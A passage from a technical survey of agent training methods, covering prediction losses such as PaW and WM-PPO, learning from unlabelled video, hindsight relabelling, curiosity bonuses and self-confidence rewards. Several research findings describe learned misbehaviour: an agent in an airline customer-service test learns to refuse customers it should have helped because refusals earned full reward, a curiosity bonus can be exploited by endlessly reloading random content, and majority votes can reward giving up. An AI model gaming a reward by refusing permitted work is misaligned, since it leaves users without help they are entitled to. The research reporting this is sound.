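With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method, PaW, raised GRPO's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3 and 4 points, comparable to the variation between runs. On questions that require a search engine, the average score rose by only 0.9 points with both models tested. Training took about 2% longer.

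The largest gain was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had failed to learn from reward alone. Trained with GRPO, it succeeded on only 4.0% of WebShop tasks because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. With the prediction loss added, it began to succeed after some rounds, and the rewards from those successes helped it reach 62.2%.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the predictions matters. When they paired actions with observations from other steps, the small model scored 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop, close to GRPO alone. Using random tokens as targets gave no real benefit either. In Che and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, mismatched targets worked almost as well as true ones. One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues' agent earned task rewards throughout, so GRPO alone already provided the generic benefits of training, such as fewer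 repeated actions.

Replacing PaW's loss with the ordinary prediction loss lowered the scores to 68.5% and 57.2%, below GRPO alone. That seems to contradict ECHO, which uses the ordinary loss and improves on GRPO. The weight given to the prediction loss may explain the difference. In PaW it can approach 1, twenty times ECHO's weight, and ECHO's own runs could collapse at 0.2. The two losses aren't scaled identically, but PaW's experiment doesn't rule out that ordinary prediction helps at a low weight.

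Two other groups tested ECHO while proposing alternatives to it. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to predict only the useful parts of an observation. The method splits a search result into sentences and measures how probable each sentence, on its own, makes the agent's actual next response. The agent learns to predict the sentences that score well above average, with less weight on those it already predicts confidently.

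In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an agent to forecast its own next three actions, rather than observations, at each step of a successful attempt. An action is usually much shorter than a web page, and almost all of it is relevant to the task.

| Test and model | GRPO | With ECHO | With the group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues, multi-search questions, 1.7B | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
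| Ran and colleagues, multi-search questions, 8B | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Ran and colleagues, WebShop, 1.7B | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Ran and colleagues, WebShop, 8B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, ALFWorld, 7B | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, WebShop, 7B | 64.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, ScienceWorld, 7B | 64.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 |

ECHO beat GRPO in six of these seven comparisons, even though both groups had a competing method to promote. On ScienceWorld, ECHO raised the success rate but lowered the average score, which gives credit for partial progress, from 52.8 to 44.8.

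Forecasting successful actions can also lower an agent's success rate, which fell from 26.2% to 16.2% in an airline customer-service test. In 38% of the test's tasks, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can earn full reward by refusing the request. Early in training, the agent succeeded 52% of the time on these tasks and 8.9% of the time on the others. Most of its successful attempts were therefore refusals, and it learned to refuse customers it should have helped.

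### Valuing a prediction

All the observation-prediction losses above score a forecast by how well it matches the real text. But a small change in the text can determine whether the agent succeeds at a task. One ScienceWorld task asks the agent to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. If the agent focuses on the air, the game continues normally, but the agent can no longer complete the task because it can't move air into a box.

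WM-PPO, the method in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, judges a predicted situation by the agent's chance of success from there, using values from PPO's critic. It keeps the world model separate from the policy, so the policy never trains on prediction. In the task above, the critics from three training runs valued focusing on air at 0.03 to 0.34 and walking to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. When the researchers continued the task after each action, none of 24 attempts succeeded after focusing on air, and 19 of 24 succeeded after walking to the hallway.

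Before building the full method, the researchers tested its parts on ALFWorld with a 4-billion-parameter model. Predicted results were accurate enough to help the critic choose among four proposed actions. The researchers also compared the critic's rankings of 195 pairs of actions with real continuations from each action. The critic ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly, but it ranked 71% correctly in the quarter of pairs where its two values differed most. It also correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had always led to success and the other never had.

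In another test, the policy learned from these comparisons and then acted without the world model. One round of training on the preferred actions, with no task reward, raised its success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training instead on the majority choice among the same four actions gave a success rate of 56.9%.

In full training, the policy proposes four actions at each step and carries out the first. The world model predicts the observation after each action, and the critic values the resulting situations. Suppose the values are 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. WM-PPO uses them in two ways:

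- **To train the policy.** Action $k$ gets an extra advantage of $w(z_k - \bar z)$, where $z_k$ is 1 for the action with the highest value and 0 for the others, and $\bar z$ is the average of the four. The best action gets $+0.75w$ and each of the others $-0.25w$.
- **To train the critic.** The average value, 0.45, becomes an additional target for the critic's estimate of the current situation.

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, depends on how reliable such comparisons have recently been. For every task, the agent makes one main attempt and three branches, each trying a different action at a random step. The outcomes show whether the action the critic preferred led to a better result. Late in ScienceWorld training, comparisons with large gaps picked the better action in 84% of the pairs whose outcomes differed, while those with smaller gaps were close to chance and got little weight.

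### WM-PPO against stronger baselines

The table gives success rates when the agent always takes its most probable action. PaW and SO-PPO, a refinement of PPO for tasks with many turns, had one run on each test, and the other methods had three.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar amount of interaction | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO, more interaction | 83.1% | 43.8% |
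| SO-PPO | 86.5% | 46.5% |
| PPO with PaW's prediction loss | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| PPO with branches but no comparisons | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| The same, with action values learned directly from results | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| WM-PPO without the extra critic target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

WM-PPO beat ordinary PPO by 24.0 percentage points on ALFWorld and 13.6 on ScienceWorld, but PPO is a weak baseline here. On ALFWorld, SO-PPO and two other refinements of PPO came within 2 points of WM-PPO. On ScienceWorld, WM-PPO beat SO-PPO by 6.5 points, but by only 2.2 when both agents chose actions at random according to their probabilities.

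Prediction seems to account for only part of the gain. On ALFWorld, a control that branched without comparing actions produced 15 points of the 24-point gain, though its results varied widely between runs. On ScienceWorld, branching added little and comparing actions added more. But a network that valued actions directly, without predicting any text, came within about a point of WM-PPO without its extra critic target. Most of that version's gain therefore seems to come from judging actions the agent didn't take, which can be done without predicting their results. The extra critic target, which relies on predicted results, added another 5.8 points on ScienceWorld.

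WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar amount of interaction. The extra compute can be worthwhile when each real step is slow or expensive. But the method needs an environment that can return to an earlier step, as does scoring steps by sampled continuations.

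## What can an agent learn from recordings that show no actions?

Most video on the internet doesn't record the actions behind what it shows, whereas an agent that learns to predict the results of its own text commands has a record of every command. A screen recording of a flight booking shows the date box change from empty to "3 March", but not whether the person typed the date, pasted it or picked it from a calendar. A cooking video doesn't show the forces in the cook's fingers, and a robot's fingers work differently from a person's. Paired supervision can't use these videos directly, because they contain inputs but no outputs to copy.

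Researchers have tried inferring the missing actions and learning a substitute for them. They have also tried using the video only to learn how scenes change, and a smaller labelled dataset to connect those changes to actions.

### Inferring the missing actions

An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the observations before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action. For example, a policy needs information about a traveller's plans to choose a departure date, but an inverse dynamics model can infer which date was chosen just by comparing the screens before and after the choice.

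Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used this idea at OpenAI to train an agent for the game Minecraft. They paid contractors to play for 1,962 hours while software logged their keys and mouse movements. On these recordings, the inverse dynamics model $p_\phi$ learned to minimise

$$L_{\text{inverse}}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T),$$

where $a_t$ is the logged action and $o_1, \dots, o_T$ are all the frames of the clip, including those after the action. On recordings held back from training, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

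The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet. They removed segments with watermarks, a picture of the player's face or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model inferred an action for every frame, and the researchers trained a policy with half a billion parameters to imitate these actions. The policy receives only current and past frames, because future frames aren't available during play.

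Without further training, the policy could chop down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. It made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training to imitate contractors building houses, it made 213 times as many tables and began to make stone tools.

Reinforcement learning then greatly improved the agent. It had 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and earned a reward for each item needed along the way. An agent that started from random parameters earned almost no reward. Even collecting one log takes 60 "attack" actions in a row, so an agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion tries. The agent that had first trained on video and then on imitating early-game clips made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts and found diamonds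 in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15%. The agent made the diamond pickaxe in only 2.5% of attempts, compared with 12% for people.

A comparison using smaller policies shows the benefit of inferring actions. Policies that imitated up to 1,000 hours of the contractors' logged play never made a crafting table. Policies made tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of automatically labelled video. The labelling model needed far less data, and in a separate test Baker and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 100 logged hours.

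Several groups now apply the method to ordinary computer use. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings labelled in this way. The company says FDM-1 can explore complex websites and carry out sequences of computer-aided design operations. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* was trained to infer keyboard and mouse actions on 267 labelled hours across 29 PC games, so one labelling model can cover many interfaces. These models can infer an action only if it leaves a visible trace. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes a model that takes ten screenshots and outputs only the inputs that the frames imply, so it may be unable to distinguish a keyboard shortcut from a menu click with the same visible result.

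### Learning a substitute for the action

A latent-action model needs no logged actions to begin with. It learns its own short code for whatever changed between two frames. In Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, one network $g$ compares the frames and writes the code $z_t$, and a second network $p$ uses the past frames and the code to predict the next frame:

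$$L = \lVert s_{t+1} - p(s_{0:t}, z_t)\rVert_1, \qquad z_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the list of numbers a pretrained video model uses to represent frame $t$, and the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real lists.

$g$ could make the prediction trivial by copying the whole next frame into the code, so designers limit how much information the code can hold. They can restrict it to a fixed set of codes, add random noise to it, or penalise the use of many of its numbers at once. A choice among eight codes, for example, carries at most three bits, which is enough to distinguish "hand moves left" from "hand moves right" but far too little to describe a kitchen. The second network already has the past frames, so a small code is most useful when it describes what can't be predicted from them, which often includes the action.

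Garrido and colleagues trained models on unfiltered internet video and spliced unrelated clips together to test whether the models were copying the next frame. A model that copied would predict the frame after a splice as well as any other, but the prediction error at least doubled for every type of code. The fixed set of codes was too restrictive for such varied video. When a man walked into the scene, the fixed set produced only a blob, while the other two types of code captured him entering.

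The man walking in also illustrates the method's main weakness. His movement is an action, but not one taken by whoever holds the camera, and the loss cannot distinguish the two. A shaking camera or leaves moving in the wind cause the same problem. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear version and relates it to principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. A camera movement that shifts every pixel can therefore take priority over a finger pressing a key. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear analysis and shows that minimising the reconstruction loss draws such unrelated changes into the code. Good reconstructions are therefore weak evidence that a code would be useful for control, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing,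 and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also points out.

A few action labels help because they push the code for an action to stay the same when only the background differs. *LAOF* (2025) instead uses optical flow, which measures how each pixel moves between frames. Training the code to account for the agent's own motion worked at least as well as methods that had real labels for 1% of the actions.

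The codes also have to be connected to real controls. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the standard procedure: learn the codes, train a policy to imitate them across the whole video collection, then use a small labelled dataset to train a decoder from codes to real actions. Garrido and colleagues instead trained a small network to turn known robot commands into codes, so that their world model could predict the result of a command. The network needed the past frames as well as the command, because the codes describe movement relative to the camera and the same command corresponds to different codes from different viewpoints. Without the frames, the network learned to output a code that meant no movement.

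With this translation, the model planned robot-arm movements about as accurately as V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that was trained on real robot actions throughout. But the test only required moving the arm to a position, without grasping anything. Training on more video improved prediction on internet video but did not clearly improve planning.

### Learning how scenes change, then planning

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, doesn't represent actions at all in its first stage. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip. An encoder $E$ turns the visible parts $x$ into a representation, and a predictor $P$ fills in the representation of the hidden parts of the full clip $y$:

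$$L = \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar E(y)\rVert_1.$$

Predicting a representation instead of pixels lets the model ignore details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. But prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every clip the same representation. To prevent this, the targets come from $\bar E$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the loss doesn't adjust directly.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot video. They call this video "unlabeled" because they used no information about the task or whether it succeeded. But the recordings include the arm's position in every frame, and the change in position between frames serves as the action. The recordings also include failed attempts, which are as useful as successes for learning what actions do.

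The robot then works towards a picture of the finished task:

1. The encoder represents the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Software samples 800 possible actions, and the predictor estimates the representation that each would lead to.
3. The software keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times.
4. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again.

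Planning each action takes 16 seconds, compared with 4 minutes using Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos also failed every pick-and-place attempt.

Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy trained by imitation. Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from. They tested both on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in that dataset, with 20 attempts at each task.

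| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the setup helped the planner. For picking and placing, it received two intermediate pictures in addition to the final one, which divided a long task into short ones. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well, because the model must infer from the image which way the arm's commands point. Octo is also weaker than current imitation-trained policies.

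The strongest successor in 2026 is Meta's *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the two-stage design but uses the improved encoder from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026). Its predictor has 8 billion parameters, up from 300 million, and was trained on 6,692 hours of recordings that include the actions of 12 kinds of robot. The robot gets a single picture of the final state, with no intermediate goals. The table compares RoboJEPA's success rates with those of two imitation-trained policies, the successors to the π0 policy that Robometer's rewards improved.

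| Task | π0-FAST | π0.5 | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 22% | 5% | 67% |
| Lift an object | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick up and place | 40% | 53% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the imitation policies received written instructions instead of pictures and were trained differently. They suspect that π0.5 never lifted an object because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data. The planner didn't have this problem, but it did worse on the longest task, which required planning furthest ahead. In simulation, only models trained with a very large amount of computation could push an object to a target, and only after training on predictions ten steps ahead instead of two.

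RoboJEPA used over 100 times as much action-labelled data as V-JEPA 2-AC, so its results provide little evidence about how far unlabelled video can replace labels. Its prediction error was close to the lowest the researchers expect from their current data, and they conclude that further progress will probably require more varied robot interaction, not just a larger model.

*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids control labels by describing actions in words. Its world model generates video of what would follow an instruction, and agents can explore the simulated world and discover its hidden properties. Keeping that world consistent over long interactions remains difficult, and a robot would still need a way to turn the words into movements.

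### How much the video itself contributes

Comparisons with Octo or π0.5 change the data, the model and the way of choosing actions all at once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of one kind of video without action labels in *V-JEPA Policy*. They trained two copies of a robot policy on the same demonstrations, with one loss for imitating the actions and another for predicting the representations of future frames. The predictor started from random parameters in one copy, while in the other it had first trained on robot videos with written instructions but no actions.

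| Test | Without the video stage | With the video stage |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated tasks as in training | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus, the same tasks with altered conditions | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated humanoid robot | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Clearing a table, real robot | 55% | 75% |
| Placing saucers in a rack, real robot | 35% | 85% |

Longer training on the demonstrations alone raised the LIBERO-Plus score only to 81.6%, so the video added something that more training on the same data did not. Part of the gain probably came from language, since the videos had written instructions attached and the largest improvement, from 64.9% to 94.6%, was on tests with reworded instructions. But success also rose from 80.7% to 93.0% when the robot started in an unusual position. With 20 attempts per task on the real robot, the saucer result is convincing but the table result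 is not.

Policies pretrained with action labels could still do better. PRTS, a larger model of this kind, cleared the table in all 20 attempts and racked the saucers in 19.

Ordinary video of people may help most with behaviour that robot demonstrations leave out. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) describes a robot policy pretrained on human videos, in which people often fumble an object and grab it again. After a failed grasp, this policy opened the gripper and tried again, while π0 and π0.5 did not. The researchers attribute the difference to the lack of repeated grasps in the other two models' demonstrations. But the policy's overall success rate was not always higher. In the banana-picking task, it and π0.5 both succeeded in about half of their ten attempts.

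## Can an agent set its own goals and rewards?

Unlike most internet video, an agent's log of its own attempts records every action, but it doesn't show which actions are worth repeating unless a person or a program supplies a reward. There are three ways to get a training signal from these attempts without a demonstration. Hindsight relabelling treats whatever the agent reached as its intended goal. Curiosity-based methods reward observations that are unfamiliar or that a model predicted badly. Confidence and majority-vote rewards train a language model towards answers it already tends to give.

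The evidence on hindsight and curiosity comes from agents that act over many steps. The tests of confidence and voting described below use questions with a single answer, so they are weaker evidence about agents.

### Turning a failure into a success at another task

Suppose a user asks for a flight to Denver on 3 March and the agent books one for 4 March. The attempt earns a reward of 0, but the same clicks would have been right for a user who wanted 4 March. Changing the date in the recorded request to 4 March turns the failed attempt into a correct example of a different task.

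For this to work, the policy must take the goal $g$ as an input, so that it gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. The simplest method then imitates the relabelled attempts:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, g'),$$

where $g'$ is a situation that the attempt reached later. This is paired supervision with the agent's own attempts as demonstrations. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies its main limitation, which is that the loss ignores what the attempt failed to reach. The agent learns how to book 4 March, but not that those clicks were wrong for 3 March.

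In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) store each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal it reached, and recompute the reward for each. The goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds, so the recorded responses stay valid under the new goal. The method needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different goal.

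Hindsight Experience Replay tests relabelling, which replaces an attempt's original goal with the outcome the agent reached. In its simplest test, the agent flips switches one at a time to match a target pattern. Each step earns 0 if the pattern matches and −1 otherwise. Suppose three switches start at 000, the target is 111, and the agent flips the first, the third and the first again, which leaves 001. All three rewards are −1, but relabelling the goal as 001 changes the last one to 0, so the attempt now contains a success. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 switches on its own, and with 50 when relabelling was added. Fifty switches have about a million billion patterns, too many for the agent to visit, so rewarding it for reaching new ones wouldn't help much.

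Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm learned none of these tasks. With relabelling it learned all three almost perfectly, although half of the training attempts at lifting started with the box already in the gripper. The most useful extra goals were positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. Several rewards based on distance to the target failed on every task, and some agents trained with them learned not to touch the box. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after the researchers retrained it with noise in the measured positions.

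### Contrastive goal-reaching with very deep networks

Contrastive reinforcement learning also uses the situations an agent reached, but as the answer to a matching problem. A critic gives a score $f(s,a,g)$ to the combination of a situation, an action and a possible goal. In training it sees one goal $g$ that the attempt really reached later, mixed with goals $g_j$ from other attempts, and it has to pick out the real one:

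$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}.$$

The sum includes the real goal. If that goal scores 2 and three others score 0, the critic gives it a probability of $e^2/(e^2+3) \approx 0.71$, for a loss of 0.34. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal it must reach. Training needs no demonstrations or task reward, but designers still decide what counts as a goal, such as a position in a maze.

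*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to simulated robots with far deeper networks than usual. Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times as high as the standard 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as high in long mazes and over 50 times as high with a humanoid robot. The score is the number of steps spent near the goal, so the largest ratios partly reflect how rarely the shallow networks got there.

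Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault a wall. On 8 of 10 tasks, the deep networks beat the other goal-reaching methods, which included two algorithms with hindsight replay and one that imitated relabelled attempts. Depth also mattered more than width. In three environments, an 8-layer network did better than any of the wider 4-layer networks.

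### Relabelling instructions written in words

A program can read off the position of a box, but it can't easily work out which written instruction an attempt happened to fulfil. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, leave this to a vision-language model with 235 billion parameters. When a group of robot attempts mostly fails, the method works as follows:

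1. The model watches a video of one failed attempt and writes an instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl". It can also answer that the robot did nothing meaningful.
2. The model grades every attempt in the group against that new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it can't tell.
3. GRPO trains the policy on the original group and on the relabelled one.

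GRPO normally assumes that the agent chose its actions under the instruction it trains on. When the two instructions differ, an exact correction multiplies the probability ratios for every step so far, and over long attempts this product typically shrank to about two trillionths. The researchers therefore correct only for the current step, which introduces a small bias but keeps training stable.

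On simulated tasks with altered instructions, this method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. A real robot that had never put a green container in a bowl succeeded 56% of the time after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. The robot result covers only one task, and a person supplied the reward for the original instruction in both cases.

Convincing controls show that the robot learned from the match between the new instructions and its behaviour. Random rewards gave little gain, although coin flips had helped Che and colleagues' household agent, and rephrasing the original instruction also gave little gain. On a microwave-closing task where GRPO never succeeded, the full method reached 94% success. This fell to 0% when the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups but kept the attempts and rewards the same.

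*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) does the same for agents that use websites and software tools. GPT-3.5 made the attempts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request for each usable failure. Each pair was kept only if a 72-billion-parameter model judged that the attempt fulfilled the new request. This turned 3,000 failures into 2,144 training examples for about $3. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model then performed on 200 new tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites.

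| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random requests | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Even training with random requests worked better than training on successes alone, so some of the gain probably comes from the additional browsing data or from the DPO stage that AgentHER adds. Matching requests contributed another 6 points. Most of the gain also came from another agent's failures, and two further rounds with the trained model's own failures raised success only to 28.2%. In *NNetNav* (2024), an agent explores a website first and a language model then writes an instruction for what the agent did, which guarantees that the instruction is feasible.

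Other language agents use hindsight without changing their weights. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrites a failed attempt as a short route to something else it saw, then saves the route in memory. This method is called ECHO but is unrelated to the prediction loss of that name. In a grid world, its average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without this memory. On questions that required asking simulated colleagues, it was less accurate than an agent that wrote general notes about its mistakes.

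All these methods depend on failures that achieve something. An agent that repeats the same useless action gives a relabeller nothing to work with.

### Rewarding the unfamiliar

Curiosity tries to produce more varied attempts in the first place. The agent earns a bonus $i_t$ on top of any task reward. In a common version, a model predicts the next observation, and the bonus is the size of its error:

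$$i_t = \lVert \hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

Training a world model reduces its prediction error, while a curious policy is rewarded for reaching states where that error is large. Suppose two numbers describe a web page, and the bonus is the squared prediction error. For a page the agent has never opened, the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the actual values are (0.8, 0.1), so the bonus is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. After a few visits the prediction is (0.7, 0.2) and the bonus is only 0.02, so the agent does better to visit other pages.

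A bonus for prediction error fails when outcomes are random. If a page shows one of two advertisements at random, coded as 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. An agent could keep collecting the bonus by reloading the page forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent can't stop watching television static.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent that earned a bonus for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict which room it would be in after the next step.

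Their remedy changes what the model has to predict. A network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat f$ learns to copy its output on the observations the agent has seen:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The outputs of $f$ are arbitrary, but the same observation always produces the same output. Once the agent has seen both advertisements often enough, $\hat f$ can match $f$ on each, and the bonus disappears even though the next advertisement is still unpredictable. This only partly solves the problem, because real static makes a new picture in every frame, so the bonus fades only if $\hat f$ generalises from old static to new.

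The table gives average final scores on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find.

| Game | PPO alone | With prediction errors | With random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
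| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The new bonus helped greatly on three games and made little difference on the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms even when they trained on the bonus alone, without the game score. Earlier agents that learned from expert demonstrations had matched or beaten human experts at this game, but they played a version without the random repeats, which is easier to memorise.

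Unfamiliar situations aren't always useful. After collecting the rewards it could reliably get, the agent often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. The bonus also did little to help the agent plan long-term. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors, and the agent seldom did this.

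For language agents, *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) proposes a related signal for when every attempt in a group fails, based on how much new ground the attempts cover.

### Rewarding confidence and agreement

A language model can also grade its own answers by how sure it is of them. One confidence reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response $y$ to a question $x$:

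$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A majority-vote reward instead compares several sampled responses and gives 1 to those with the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. Neither reward depends on the correct answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what voting does. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy for the current vote raises that probability to

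$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose a model is asked how long a flight takes if it leaves Boston at 9:00 and lands in Denver at 11:30 local time. Denver is two hours behind, so the correct answer is 4.5 hours. The model gives this answer 35% of the time, but 40% of the time it ignores the time zones and answers 2.5 hours. With $\beta = 1$, three full updates raise the wrong answer from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93%, while the correct answer falls to 4%. Real training moves only part of the way at each update, but in the same direction. If the starting percentages were swapped, the correct answer would rise to 93% instead. Voting therefore helps when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one, and otherwise reinforces the most common mistake.

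He and colleagues found both effects when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. They tuned four settings for each of five such rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 rounds.

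The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities gives short answers higher rewards, since the product for ten tokens at 0.9 each is 0.35, while for a hundred it is 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but encourages repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was based on voting.

He et al. also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward, to see whether training ever corrects mistakes. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

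Collapse also depends on the number of problems. Models trained on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable for 600 rounds, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training on just 32 problems improved scores on other tests, even when the majority answer to those problems was almost always wrong. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, and that greater confidence still helps on other problems where the answer it initially prefers is right. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to the way training on one problem alters answers to others. In its simulations, models that start out confident never collapse, even with much longer training. This may explain why, in He and colleagues' tests, a model that had already trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed stable throughout while its base version collapsed.

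Self-grading works better when checking is easier than solving. On puzzles that ask for a sum reaching a target number, He and colleagues had the model check its own solutions and used those checks as the reward. An instruction-trained version improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80%, and the base model did much better with this reward than with a confidence reward.

These experiments all involve one response and one final answer. Majority voting is harder to apply to agents, because it needs results that a program can match. A program could pick the most common ticket from ten attempts at a booking, but ten holiday itineraries would probably all differ. A majority vote can also reward giving up, as when six attempts misread the calendar and report that no flights are available, while four find the right ticket.

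## How are corrections to the agent's own attempts used?

An agent that rewards itself for agreement or confidence can't discover that its most common answer is wrong. A teacher, which may be a person, a program or another model, can supply a better action. The simplest way to use a teacher is to have the agent copy the teacher's attempts, which is paired supervision. Another way is to let the agent act and then ask the teacher what it would have done in each situation the agent reached. If an agent looking for flights ends up on the hotel page, recordings of the teacher's own attempts probably don't include that page, but a teacher who reviews the agent's attempt can supply the click that leads back.

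### DAgger

DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, is the original form of this idea:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The current policy attempts the task, and software records every situation it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken there.
4. A new policy trains on the labelled situations from all rounds so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

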